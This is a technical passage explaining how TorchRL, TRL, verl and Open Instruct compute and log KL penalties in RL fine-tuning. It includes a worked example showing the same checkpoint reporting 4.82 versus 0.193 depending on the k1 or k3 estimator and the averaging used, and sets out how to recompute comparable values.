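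Reversing the arguments to TorchRL's function produces the inverted k3 described in an earlier section. The function can't detect the mistake because its inputs don't identify which model generated the text. It returns one value per token, and the calling program does the masking and averaging.

TorchRL uses the same formula in its GRPO and supervised fine-tuning losses. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens usually come from a dataset that neither model generated, so the term's value does not estimate the KL between the models, though it can still discourage differences between them on that text.

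### A logged KL without a penalty

A training log can include a KL curve even if the run had no KL penalty. One example is the OLMo 2 run that Lambert shows, which had a β of 0 and comes from a public Open Instruct log. The run applied GRPO to the base model without supervised fine-tuning first and lasted about a million episodes.

Someone who knew only the library might assume Open Instruct's usual coefficient of 0.05 and credit the penalty with keeping the KL under control.

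TRL's GRPO trainer doesn't directly support logging the KL without penalising it, because a `beta` of 0 turns off both the reference model and the metric. A very small positive `beta` would be a workaround. In verl, `use_kl_loss` controls the metric regardless of the coefficient, so turning it on with `kl_loss_coef` at 0 should log the KL without a penalty.

### One checkpoint in two libraries

Suppose one team uses TRL's PPO trainer and another uses verl with the penalty in the loss. Both set β to 0.05 and plot a curve labelled "KL". TRL subtracts summed k1 from the reward, and verl adds k3, averaged over pooled tokens, to the loss.

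In this example, both programs receive the same checkpoint and the same two responses, so only the software differs. At every position, the policy's token probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) and the reference model's are (0.5, 0.5). The first response has 10 tokens and the second has 40.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | KL on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7 A, 3 B | 33 A, 7 B | |
| Summed k1 | 0.54 | 9.10 | 4.82, the mean per response |
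| Summed k3 | 2.42 | 7.22 | 0.193, the mean over 50 tokens |

For the same model and text, one team reports 4.82 and the other reports 0.193. These differ by a factor of 25, which is the average response length. k1 and k3 give the same batch total, 9.64, only because A and B appear in the batch in exactly the policy's proportions. On the first response alone, k3 is more than four times k1.

A run that reports a smaller KL can have a stronger penalty. In this example, a token has no effect on later ones. If both programs average the policy loss over pooled tokens, the average gradient of the penalty before any normalisation is 0.05 × 0.222 = 0.011 with k1 in the reward and 0.05 × 0.300 = 0.015 with k3 in the loss. The k3 run therefore has the stronger pull towards the reference, although it reports the smaller KL. Normalising the reward can change this.

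To compare the two curves properly, both teams need the log-probability of every sampled token under the policy and the reference, and the mask that marks which tokens count. They can then recompute k1 for each token, sum it within each response, and report the mean per response with the mean response length. They should apply the same rules to padding, tool output and the end-of-text token. They can also calculate k3 from the same records to check against k1.

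The team also has to confirm which version of the policy produced the stored log-probabilities. A program may save them when it generates a batch and then update the policy several times. The saved values give the KL between the policy that generated the batch, π_old, and the reference. To compute the KL for the updated policy, the team needs new log-probabilities and either new responses or importance weights.

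Some differences require running the models again. If the runs used different reference models, a team has to score the text under a common one. If one program stored log-probabilities after applying a temperature of 0.7, a team can't undo the scaling from the sampled tokens' values alone, because the correction depends on the whole vocabulary. verl's inference engine returns "processed" log-probabilities by default, so this is worth checking even when the records look complete.

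If only the plotted curves and average response lengths are available, a rough conversion is still possible. Dividing TRL's 4.82 by the mean length of 25 tokens gives 0.193 nats per token. For k1, this quotient is exactly the mean over pooled tokens. It approximates verl's k3 figure in most batches, but less reliably as the policy moves away from the reference.
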